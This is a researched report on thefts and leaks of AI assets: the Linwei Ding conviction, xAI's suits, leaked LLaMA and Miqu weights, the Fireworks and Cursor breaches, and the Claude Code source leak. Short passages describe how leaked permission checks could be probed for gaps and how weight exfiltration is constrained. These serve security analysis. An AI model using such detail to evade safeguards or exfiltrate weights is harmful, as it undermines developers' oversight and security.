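Google learned around 29 December that Ding had appeared at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It cut off his network access, locked his laptop and searched his activity records, where it found the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023. Security footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on three days in December when he was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this to be done while he was travelling.

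Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight, and then obtained a warrant for the contents of his two accounts. Google had records of the main theft all along but examined them only after Ding had publicly advertised his new company.

### How much did he take?

Published figures for the theft range from 500 files to 14,000 pages. The fullest count appears in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, a report on a hearing in May 2026. The figures measure different things:

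| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Files with confidential information in Ding's first account, as prosecutors counted them in March 2024 | U.S. Department of Justice, first indictment |
| More than 1,000 files | Files with confidential information in the same account, as prosecutors counted them in February 2025 | U.S. Department of Justice, superseding indictment |
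| 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages | Everything that the government said Ding had transferred in 2022 and 2023 | Courthouse News |
| 105 documents | The documents that the government said contained trade secrets | Courthouse News |
| More than 2,000 pages | Confidential information containing trade secrets, according to the evidence at trial | U.S. Department of Justice, statement on the verdict |

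The two indictments cover the same account and the same dates, so the increase from 500 to 1,000 files reflects a fuller count, not a second theft. The 105 documents probably make up the 2,000 pages, at about 20 pages each, although the Justice Department does not say so.

News reports have confused some of these numbers. Infobae, summarising earlier Reuters coverage, reports that 105 of the 14,000 pages contained trade secrets, but Courthouse News and Bloomberg Government both describe the 105 items as documents. Mint reports that prosecutors presented "more than 500" files at trial, but that figure comes from the first indictment.

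Prosecutors asked the jury to find that 105 of the 1,255 documents contained trade secrets. They regarded the other 1,150 as confidential, but public accounts don't describe them, so we can't tell from the case whether they contain more of the same material or something quite different.

### The defence

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secrets. The trial began in January 2026 and lasted 11 days.

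Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that his lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors in her opening statement that they were not there to decide whether he had been a bad employee. The defence said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents he had copied, and that Google labelled confidential material incoherently. If so, Google had arguably not taken the reasonable measures to protect secrecy that the law requires of a trade secret's owner.

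According to the U.S. Department of Justice, however, Google gave access to the trade secrets only to employees whose work related to them. It also required every employee to sign a confidentiality agreement and logged activity on its network. The two accounts may partly concern different files, since the defence spoke of "many" of the documents without saying how many of those were among the 105. A company can also keep a design from competitors while sharing it widely among employees who have promised to keep it confidential. But if 160,000 people could open some of the 105 documents, Google guarded parts of its AI infrastructure rather loosely.

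Ding's lawyers also argued that he had done nothing with the documents. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his attorney Grant Fondo told the jury in closing. This was not a complete defence, because the theft statute requires an intention to benefit someone other than the owner, whether or not anyone actually benefits. Whether the documents were used still matters for judging the damage. No published evidence shows that Rongshu, Zhisuan or anyone else built a system from them, and Ding's lawyers later described Zhisuan as defunct.

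On 29 January, after deliberating for about three hours, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction on economic espionage charges related to AI.

### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Judge Vince Chhabria expressed doubts about the espionage charges long before the trial. In April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

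Judge Chhabria refused to dismiss the charges. Ding's lawyers had argued that no foreign government sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria ruled that the statute's text does not require this and that the word "espionage" in its title does not add such a requirement, according to Courthouse News. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese state, but not that anyone in Beijing had asked for the files. In June 2025, Chhabria called the claim that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself "dubious", according to Law360.

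After the verdict, Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. Chhabria rejected his complaint that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). The espionage counts were harder to decide because Ding had finished the main uploads by early May 2023, while the evidence of his interest in the Chinese state came from the last months of that year.

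At the hearing in May 2026, prosecutors tried to close this gap by arguing that the December download was a second theft, committed when Ding already had state bodies in mind. Chhabria replied that he did not understand how moving already stolen files "to a different medium" could count as stealing them. Prosecutor Casey Boome also argued that a juror could infer from Ding's conduct in November what he had intended several months earlier. Chhabria called that inference "too great a leap".

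Ding had a reasonable basis for disputing that he took the files to help the Chinese state. Someone who takes files to start a company may think about public contracts and subsidies only later, when the company needs money. The timeline fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a plan to help the state from the beginning, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Judge Chhabria upheld the theft convictions on 29 June. He wrote that prosecutors had offered "overwhelming evidence" that, during the uploads, Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it.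 The evidence from the end of 2023 suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the ruling as quoted by MLex.

Chhabria also called Ding's efforts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) cite the ruling as an example of how a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof that he meant to help a foreign government.

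### The sentence and the appeals

The recommended range under the federal sentencing guidelines was zero to six months, according to Infobae's summary of a Bloomberg Law report. That was very low for a case the government had presented as a serious threat to US technological leadership. Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison, the defence asked for three months of home confinement, and the probation office recommended at most six months, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*.

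On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He went above the recommended range because he thought that range did not reflect the seriousness of the crime. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint, which cited the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier word "disorganized", but he may have considered the copying systematic and the plans for using the documents feeble.

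Reports disagree about Ding's fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and Soha both report $2,500. Mint and NDTV Profit report $25,000, but both rely on KQED, so they count as one source. The lower figure therefore has somewhat better support, but only the written judgment can settle which is correct. Ding must also pay restitution, which Miller reports as nearly $190,000 and Mint as more than $189,000. Soha reports more than $198,000, possibly because two digits were swapped.

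Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing his acquittal on the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). If it wins, the appeals court could restore the jury's verdict on those counts without a second trial. As of late October 2026, both the theft convictions and the espionage acquittal still stood.

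### Infrastructure secrets and the Chinese state

The theft and the type of asset are both graded "proved in court". A jury found that Ding stole secrets about chips, networks and the software that runs them, and the judge upheld that finding. None of the charges mentions model weights, training data, methods for training a particular model, or safety knowledge. The case is therefore firm evidence that someone wanted Google's AI infrastructure badly enough to steal secrets about it. It can't establish that Ding took nothing else, because 1,150 of the documents remain undescribed.

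The claim that Ding meant to help the Chinese government is now graded "only alleged". There is good evidence that he hoped for state money and state customers by the end of 2023, but this doesn't show that officials recruited him, directed the copying or received a file. The acquittal doesn't prove that the government had no interest in the documents, because the court was deciding what Ding knew and intended.

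The US State Department responded to the case on 19 October 2026 by imposing sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to the Associated Press, it said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets. The claim that the company benefited is "stated by a government", and the published accounts of the trial don't show what the benefit was.

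The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan. The U.S. Department of Justice had alleged that Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both statements could be true if the affiliate never paid, but neither side has said so publicly. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets. In its published accusation about Zhisuan and its backers, the State Department does not claim that the Chinese government received Google's documents.

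## What do other cases against departing employees say was taken?

In August 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued Xuechen Li, a departing engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, accusing him of taking its secrets. A month later it made the same accusation in a suit against OpenAI over eight people who had left xAI to work there. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently dismissed the suit against OpenAI in June 2026, when the one against Li was still open. Neither case produced a trial like Linwei Ding's, so most of what outsiders know about what was allegedly taken comes from xAI.

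Both suits are civil. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets the owner of a trade secret sue a person or company that misappropriated it, without waiting for prosecutors to bring charges. The owner can win money or a court order, and at trial only has to prove that its claims are more likely true than not.

### How Li left xAI

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped develop and train Grok, and according to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), his work gave him access to components across the company's whole technology stack. In June and July 2025 he sold about $7 million of his xAI shares with the company's help. He received the last of the money on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled.

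He resigned three days later, having already accepted an offer from OpenAI to start on 19 August. On 1 August, his last day at xAI, he signed a certificate stating that he had searched for company documents and returned them all.

xAI found the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened, during a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving its systems. Google, by contrast, took about a year and a half to discover Ding's first uploads. Finding the copying quickly helps xAI show that it took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. The company lists several other measures, including background checks, encrypted disks and confidentiality agreements.

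### What Li admitted, by xAI's account

Li and his criminal defence lawyer met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August. According to xAI, he admitted orally and in a handwritten statement that he had taken files intentionally and had tried to hide it by deleting system logs, renaming files and compressing them before the upload. xAI says he also conceded that the material included trade secrets.

xAI paraphrases the handwritten statement in its account of the meetings and does not quote it. Li has since denied wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, a Reuters report from June 2026. The denial doesn't necessarily contradict the admissions, since he could accept that he copied files and still dispute that they were trade secrets or that he meant to use them. He might also dispute xAI's version of what he said.

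The admissions that xAI attributes to Li in its account of the two meetings do not include giving the files to OpenAI or anyone else. The company's warning that competitors "such as OpenAI" could use the files is a statement about their value.

The two sides also disputed access to Li's accounts. On 18 August he signed an agreement to let investigators copy his devices and accounts. xAI then found that he had left out the password for the account to which he had uploaded the files. He had changed that password on 11 August, after receiving the company's demand letter. The investigators also found accounts that he had not listed. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember the password or the other accounts. xAI called this deceit and went to court on 28 August.

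### What the files contained

xAI claims to have lost secrets worth billions of dollars, but it describes them very loosely. In its complaint against Li, it calls them "cutting-edge AI technologies" with better features than ChatGPT's and says they could save a competitor years of engineering. It also lists the kinds of trade secrets it owns, including model weights, training data, tuning methods and system prompts (standing instructions to a model), but it doesn't claim that Li took something of each kind.

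Companies have good reasons to be vague about what they say was taken. Describing secrets precisely in a public filing would reveal them. xAI also could not open the account that held the files when it sued, and Li had allegedly renamed and compressed them before uploading them.

Later descriptions are more definite. By the first hearing, xAI was accusing Li of stealing its "entire code base", according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). In *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, the law firm Beck Reed Riden summarizes xAI's later allegation that he uploaded all of Grok's source code to his personal accounts on iCloud and GitHub, a service where programmers store code.

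Grok's source code might well include the model's training settings, which OpenAI had the data and computing power to use. The case counts as "capability" because xAI doesn't list any safety material among what it says was taken.

Li's copying is graded "admitted by the victim", since xAI has the logs and confirms that its files left its control. xAI's claims about the extent and value of the material are "only alleged". A company suing for damages and a court order has an incentive to make the loss look large, whereas a company that has suffered a break-in usually wants the public to think that little was lost, as Mercor did when it called itself one of thousands of victims.

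### The restraining order and the criminal inquiry

On 2 September 2025 Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted xAI a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that holds matters in place until a fuller hearing. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's material. He also had to list every place he had kept it.

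The order barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information was gone. Until then, he also could not discuss generative AI with OpenAI's employees, suppliers or customers.

Lin found that the evidence met the standard for a temporary order, which is well short of finding that Li stole trade secrets. Li's lawyer conceded early in the hearing that some such order would follow, according to Bloomberg Law. The lawyer objected that parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a potential criminal case. Lin gave Li a day to say which parts he refused to obey under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to testify against themselves. She added that the ban on competing work did not seem to raise that problem.

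The headline of the same Bloomberg Law report mentions a criminal probe. An investigation may end without charges, and news reports on Lin's final ruling for OpenAI nine months later mention only xAI's civil claims against Li, which xAI was still pursuing as of mid-June 2026.

### The suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight of its employees in a "hiring spree" meant to gain access to proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI had supposedly picked out Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, for their access to source code, and offered them large sums to steal it on their way out.

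The accusations against the eight varied greatly in seriousness. Fraiture allegedly moved source code and other confidential material to a personal laptop. Beck Reed Riden describes part of it as code for xAI's infrastructure and its inference clusters, the groups of processors that run a finished model to answer users' questions. Ding took the same kind of asset, AI infrastructure, from Google. Fraiture later joined OpenAI, but by xAI's account he had deleted the code while xAI still employed him.

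The third person at the centre of the complaint was a senior finance executive. xAI accused him of a "corrupt bargain" to exploit its confidential information for OpenAI's benefit, but did not allege that he had copied any files. It also claimed that OpenAI wanted one former employee for his knowledge of xAI's data-centre operations. This knowledge is valuable to any developer trying to bring thousands of processors into service quickly, and an employee can take it without copying anything. It is also hard to separate from ordinary professional experience, which the law does not treat as a trade secret. According to OpenAI, xAI alleged only that the remaining five employees had changed jobs.

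### OpenAI's denial

OpenAI (2025) denied the accusations in an answer filed on 2 October. It said that Li had never worked for the company, had not transferred any source code to it and had not told it that he had downloaded any. It also said that it requires new employees to agree not to bring in confidential information from earlier employers. According to OpenAI, the finance executive had no contact with the company until several weeks after he left xAI, and he had resigned because he objected to unlawful activity there. The claim about why he resigned comes from an arbitration demand he had filed and is unproven.

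The most suspicious-looking detail in xAI's case was a link that an OpenAI recruiter told Li she was sending him on 24 July, the day before he copied the files. xAI believed it led to a cloud storage location. OpenAI replied that it led to a recruiting portal with documents about pay and benefits, where Li had no permission to upload anything, and reproduced the emails in its answer. xAI alleged that Li had put the code in his personal cloud account, so even in its version of events the code did not go where the link led.

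xAI also alleged that Li had shared confidential information with OpenAI in an apparent interview presentation on 13 July. OpenAI's lawyers said in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the evidence would show "unequivocally" that no such presentation took place.

OpenAI also complained that its lawyers had repeatedly asked xAI which information was missing, so they could check whether any had reached OpenAI, and that xAI had sued without answering. If OpenAI's account is accurate, xAI passed up a simple way to limit the damage from a leak it regarded as a grave threat.

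### Why the judge dismissed the case

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes that the facts in it are true, but doesn't have to accept bare conclusions, and considers whether those facts would plausibly amount to a legal wrong. Much of xAI's case against OpenAI rested on statements made "on information and belief", which lawyers use for things their client suspects but cannot yet support from direct knowledge.

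xAI could have connected OpenAI to the alleged thefts in several ways. OpenAI might have obtained or used the secrets itself. It might have been answerable for employees who used them in their new jobs. Or it might have induced people to steal them while they still worked for xAI. OpenAI argued that the complaint lacked the facts for any of these. Li never became an employee, Fraiture had deleted his copy before he started, and recruiters' calls and generous pay are normal in the industry.

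Lin agreed on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She found no facts indicating that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal, or that the former xAI employees had used stolen secrets while working at OpenAI. According to her order, cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), xAI had instead pointed to eight people who left at around the same time.

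She wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple" of the employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) summarizes this as xAI having sued the wrong party.

Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. The company asked for six months to investigate, but she refused on 9 March, reasoning that it should have looked into the facts before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

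The version xAI filed later that month focused on Li's presentation and on training methods. According to CNA, xAI now alleged that OpenAI wanted secrets behind Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, because OpenAI knew its next version of ChatGPT could not compete on complex reasoning. OpenAI was supposedly behind in two areas that Li understood. One was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the habits that earn a good score. The other was post-training more generally, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

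This gave OpenAI a motive, but the same motive would explain ordinary recruitment equally well. A developer that is weak in reinforcement learning will naturally try to hire people who are good at it and ask them about their experience.

Lin made much the same point when she dismissed the case again on 15 June. She ruled that asking candidates about their past work is routine, and that a contrary decision could expose employers to liability whenever they asked. She found nothing to show that OpenAI had pushed Li to reveal anything confidential, or that its engineers knew he might have done so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that the order did not allow xAI to amend its complaint again.

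One allegation in the new complaint would have been much more damaging if xAI could have supported it. Beck Reed Riden report xAI's claim that Li opened the accounts holding Grok's code from OpenAI's network, and that OpenAI learned of this while "onboarding" him. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier filings. OpenAI says that Li never joined, and points out that xAI admitted this in its first complaint. The claim is possible, since a recruit can visit an office or complete paperwork before his start date, but the case still failed.

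### Why use is hard to prove

The court dismissed the suit because xAI failed to state a case against OpenAI. The suit ended before trial, so no court examined OpenAI's systems or decided whether xAI's methods had influenced them. Another Beck Reed Riden article, *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, argues that xAI would have faced a harder problem if the case had continued. When a salesman takes a customer list to a competitor and the competitor starts calling those customers, it is easy to infer that the competitor used the list, but it is much harder to show that a particular file or technique shaped a large AI model.

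Training methods are the hardest secrets to trace. Suppose an engineer remembers which of ten ways of scoring a model's answers worked best. His new employer tries that one first and saves several months of experiments. The finished model may be somewhat better at mathematics, but its answers don't show where the idea came from, and the company might have found the same method by itself. Copied source code is easier to trace if investigators can search the new employer's files, which they normally can't do until a judge lets the case proceed.

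Lawsuits will therefore tend to be against people who copy files, since file transfers leave logs, and seldom against people who simply remember a training method, even if that method is worth more than the files.

### Other recent suits and charges

Another Musk company, the social network X, sued a former lead engineer, Yao Yue, in December 2025. X alleges that Yue, who ran the team that worked on making its infrastructure efficient, downloaded 6 million lines of source code to USB drives and used the code to start a company called IOP Systems (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft*, 2025). X had fired her after she criticised Musk on social media. The code contains tools for running the social network cheaply. Some of the same engineering skills matter in an AI data centre, but X describes the code as part of its platform and not as a system for training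 or running models, so the case counts as "neither".

Suing the new employer went better in a dispute between two suppliers of AI training data. In April 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant while the case continues. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the order forbids the defendants to use, disclose or destroy confidential information they allegedly obtained while interviewing and hiring one of the plaintiff's employees. The secrets may have been training data, customer details or both, but the case counts as "neither" because they are not described.

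In 2026, US prosecutors accused engineers of sending processor secrets from Google and other companies to Iran. The charges appear to concern mobile phone processors, which can run small AI models but whose designs would be of little use for building a data centre to train large ones. If so, the case belongs under "neither", although Google is also the company that lost its TPU designs to Ding. The accusations remain "only alleged", and sending secrets to Iran would not by itself prove that the Iranian government received them.

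### The self-driving cases

Developers of self-driving cars had disputes over departing engineers several years before the makers of language models did. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before founding a start-up that Uber bought. The files included designs for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Uber settled during the trial in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, without admitting that it had used Waymo's secrets. Levandowski pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document, an internal progress report. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. FBI agents arrested the Apple engineer Xiaolang Zhang in July 2018 as he was about to fly to China, where he planned to work for an electric-car start-up. He pleaded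 guilty in 2022 to stealing a trade secret from Apple's car project. Both engineers admitted taking secrets, but Levandowski admitted stealing only one document after being accused of downloading about 14,000 files, which is a reason for caution about how much Li took.

The table sets out the cases as they stood at the latest public report of each.

| Case | Secret alleged | Asset type | Destination | Outcome |
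|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI against Li | Grok's source code | Capability | Personal storage; he had a job offer from a rival | Temporary restraining order in 2025; suit open in June 2026 |
| xAI against OpenAI | Source code, training methods, data-centre know-how | Capability | Rival | Dismissed for good in June 2026 |
| X against Yue | Code for running a social network | Neither | Start-up | Filed in December 2025; only alleged |
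| Two AI data suppliers | Undescribed confidential information | Neither, for lack of detail | Rival | Preliminary injunction in April 2026 |
| Engineers accused over Iran | Processor designs, apparently for phones | Neither | Iran; recipient unproven | Charged in 2026; only alleged |
| Waymo against Uber | Self-driving sensor designs and other files | Capability | Start-up, then rival | Settled in 2018; engineer pleaded guilty over one document |
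| Apple engineer Zhang | Material from a self-driving car project | Capability | Start-up in China | Guilty plea in 2022 |

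## Have model weights or product code been stolen or leaked?

As of mid-November 2026, no developer of the most capable closed models has publicly confirmed a theft of its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Since then one named company, Fireworks AI, has reported that intruders took data that included model weights, but it mainly runs models for other businesses.

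The outsiders who used Claude Mythos in April 2026 got the model's answers but not its weights, and xAI's main claim against Xuechen Li concerns Grok's source code. The best-known leaks are older than both cases and began with copies that developers had handed out themselves.

### LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights each. Meta sent the weights only to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that ruled out commercial use.

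About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. People then shared them through BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. The four models totaled roughly 220 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive.

The leak most likely came from a researcher whom Meta had approved, or from someone who got approval under false pretences. There is no sign that anyone broke into Meta's computers. Meta lost control of the weights against its wishes, but it had already given copies to many people outside the company, so the leak was more a breach of the licence than a theft of closely guarded files.

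Anyone who downloaded the models could run them and train them further without Meta's permission or knowledge. Neither required much money. By mid-March 2023, a programmer had run the smallest model on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had spent less than $600 turning it into an assistant that followed instructions. The original LLaMA models had few safeguards to remove, because they predicted text and had not been trained to refuse requests.

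Meta asked websites to take the files down, but it could not delete the copies on people's own computers. Bengio and colleagues explain that once any model becomes public, removing it from a hosting site stops many casual users, but a determined person can find another copy. The leak mattered less after July 2023, when Meta let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

### The Mistral model called "miqu"

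In late January 2024, an anonymous account put a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only through its paid service. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, acknowledged that the model was Mistral's and said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it.

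The customer had the weights lawfully so that it could start working with Mistral's technology early, but its employee did not have permission to publish them. Of the categories used for other cases, the closest is theft by an employee, although this employee worked for the customer, not for Mistral.

Mensch described the model as an old one that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning that it stored each weight less precisely to make the file smaller, which reduced its quality somewhat. Anyone who downloaded it could still use their own machine to run a model close to Mistral's best commercial one. Mensch had an interest in making the leak sound minor, but he also acted as if it was minor when he publicly suggested that the person who posted the model might credit Mistral.

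The Miqu leak comes closer than the LLaMA leak to a theft of closed weights from a leading developer, because Mistral had shared the model only with selected customers. But Mistral had made the model by further training Llama 2, which anyone could download, so only what that training added was secret.

### Weights taken by intruders

Smaller companies have lost models to outsiders who broke in. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells story-writing and image-generating software, announced a breach of its code repositories, and its image models soon circulated on file-sharing networks. The company confirmed that it had lost software and source code. The image models were privately improved versions of Stable Diffusion, which is freely available.

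In September 2026, Google reported that attackers had stolen drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare company and threatened to publish both unless it paid, according to SiliconANGLE. If the stolen files included the model's weights and accompanying software, whoever holds them could presumably run the model without the company. Google did not name the company or explain what the model does, and a model used in drug research may be far smaller and more specialised than Claude or Gemini.

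The healthcare company evidently used AI but did not develop frontier models. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in the second quarter of 2026 attackers went beyond AI laboratories and also targeted organisations that use AI in government, the military and healthcare. A hospital group or drug company may have a valuable model but lack the security budget of Google or OpenAI, though Google has not said how this company protected its model.

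Fireworks, based in San Mateo, California, supplies computing and software for running AI models to more than 10,000 customers. On 9 November 2026 it told some of them about a breach, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports what the company said about both incidents.

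Fireworks discovered the first incident on 6 October. The security firm Palo Alto Networks attributed it to a well-known criminal group that was after money. The group took account and billing information and credentials for other systems. The second incident began on 23 October at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, intruders reached those machines through the provider, ran an unauthorised program on them and obtained more customer data.

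According to the Russian business magazine Инк, Fireworks listed model weights and datasets among the compromised data. Seyfferth (2026) also says the breach affected weights, in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, while Greig refers more loosely to datasets and "other AI-related data".

Accounts differ about which incident exposed this material. Инк links the weights to the second breach. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says the first breach reached datasets and "partially created" AI models. The partial models may be checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training. Both accounts could be right if intruders found AI material each time.

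How much the loss matters depends on whose weights they were, which none of these reports specifies. Fireworks gives developers access to open-weight models, and a stolen copy of one would be worth nothing because the thief could have downloaded it for free. If the files held a version that a customer had trained on its own data, the customer lost a private asset that the thief could run at once. The word "compromised" also does not make clear whether the intruders copied the weights or only had access to them.

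The table grades the loss of the weights in each case. All of them count as "capability".

| Case | Who held the weights lawfully | How they got out | Grade for the loss of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | NovelAI | Intrusion | Reported by the press |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Meta and approved researchers | Someone shared a researcher's copy, it appears | Admitted by the victim |
| Miqu, 2024 | Mistral and early customers | A customer's employee posted them | Admitted by the victim |
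| Healthcare company, 2026 | The company | Intrusion | None, because Google did not name the victim |
| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Fireworks, and probably its customers | Intrusion, in one incident through a cloud provider | Admitted by the victim, without details |

### The source code of Claude Code

The largest publicly described loss of product code at a frontier developer was an accidental leak of code from Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. The program runs on the user's computer and sends each request to Claude on servers that Anthropic or a cloud provider operates. Claude replies with a step, such as opening a file or running a test. The program carries out the step, returns the result to Claude and repeats this until the task is done.

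The program itself takes a lot of engineering. It determines which files and earlier messages Claude sees, which tools Claude can use, and when to stop and ask the user for permission.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic released an update through npm, a public library from which programmers install software. Companies usually condense the code in such releases, which makes it very hard for people to read. This update also contained a source map, a file that links the condensed code to the original so that a company's own programmers can find faults. Anyone who opened the map could recover about 512,000 lines of readable source code in some 1,900 files.

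A security researcher pointed out the file the same day, and copies spread quickly. Anthropic said that human error in packaging the release had caused the leak, that nobody had breached its security, and that the release exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The release did not include Claude's weights either, since the program only communicates with a model that runs elsewhere.

Anthropic asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove copies. Its first request took down thousands of repositories, including some Anthropic had not meant to target, and the company withdrew most of the request. By then programmers had begun to rewrite the program in other programming languages.

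The code showed how Anthropic organises long tasks, how the program tracks what it has done, and what standing instructions it gives Claude. It also contained unfinished features and internal model names. A competitor could study the design and learn something about Anthropic's plans.

Some of the material related to safety, including checks on which commands Claude may run without asking the user and instructions on how Claude should handle requests related to hacking. Public analyses of the code described both these safety measures and the features that make the product work, so the case is coded "mixed". An attacker could look for gaps in the checks, and another developer could copy them to make its own tool safer.

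The safety material was a small part of the exposed code, and it did not reveal how Anthropic trains Claude to refuse dangerous requests. Gekker and colleagues point out that many of a model's safeguards are in its weights or in closely connected parts of the model. The exposed code contained rules that operate around the model. Because Anthropic published the file itself, the route is exposure and the grade is "admitted by the victim".

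### The code taken from Cursor

Seven months later, intruders stole product code from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. According to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, Cursor used Fireworks to train and run models and had given it a key to a shared storage area. The intruders got the key through the Fireworks breach.

Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* reports that the storage area held records of sessions, mostly from 2025, in which Cursor's AI agents had worked on users' programming tasks. Some included passwords or access keys that nobody had removed. The intruders used these credentials to get into other Cursor systems and reach archived code repositories that were not part of the live product.

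On 29 October they also planted a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. Up to 5,000 users received it during the roughly 11 hours it was available. The incident had no reported connection to the code Anthropic exposed in March, and Cursor's account does not describe a breach of Anthropic's systems.

The session records may have been more valuable to an AI developer than the old code. According to TecnoAndroid, they came from users who had not turned on Cursor's privacy mode, so their data could be used for training. A record of an agent solving a real programming problem step by step can help teach another agent to do the same. The case therefore counts as "capability", and Cursor has admitted the loss. The intruders' behaviour suggests that they were more interested in the passwords. The security firm Wiz, which calls the wider series of attacks on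 AI developers' platforms "Black October", says the aim was to steal credentials.

### Why are thefts of weights so rare in public records?

Model weights are the asset a thief could use most directly, but the thefts from frontier developers for which there is firm evidence involved other things, such as Google's infrastructure documents. Several explanations are possible, and some have much more evidence than others.

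The size of model weight files makes them harder for an outside attacker to steal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes that such an attacker must send the weights out over the server's network, and that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Transferring that much data takes time, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

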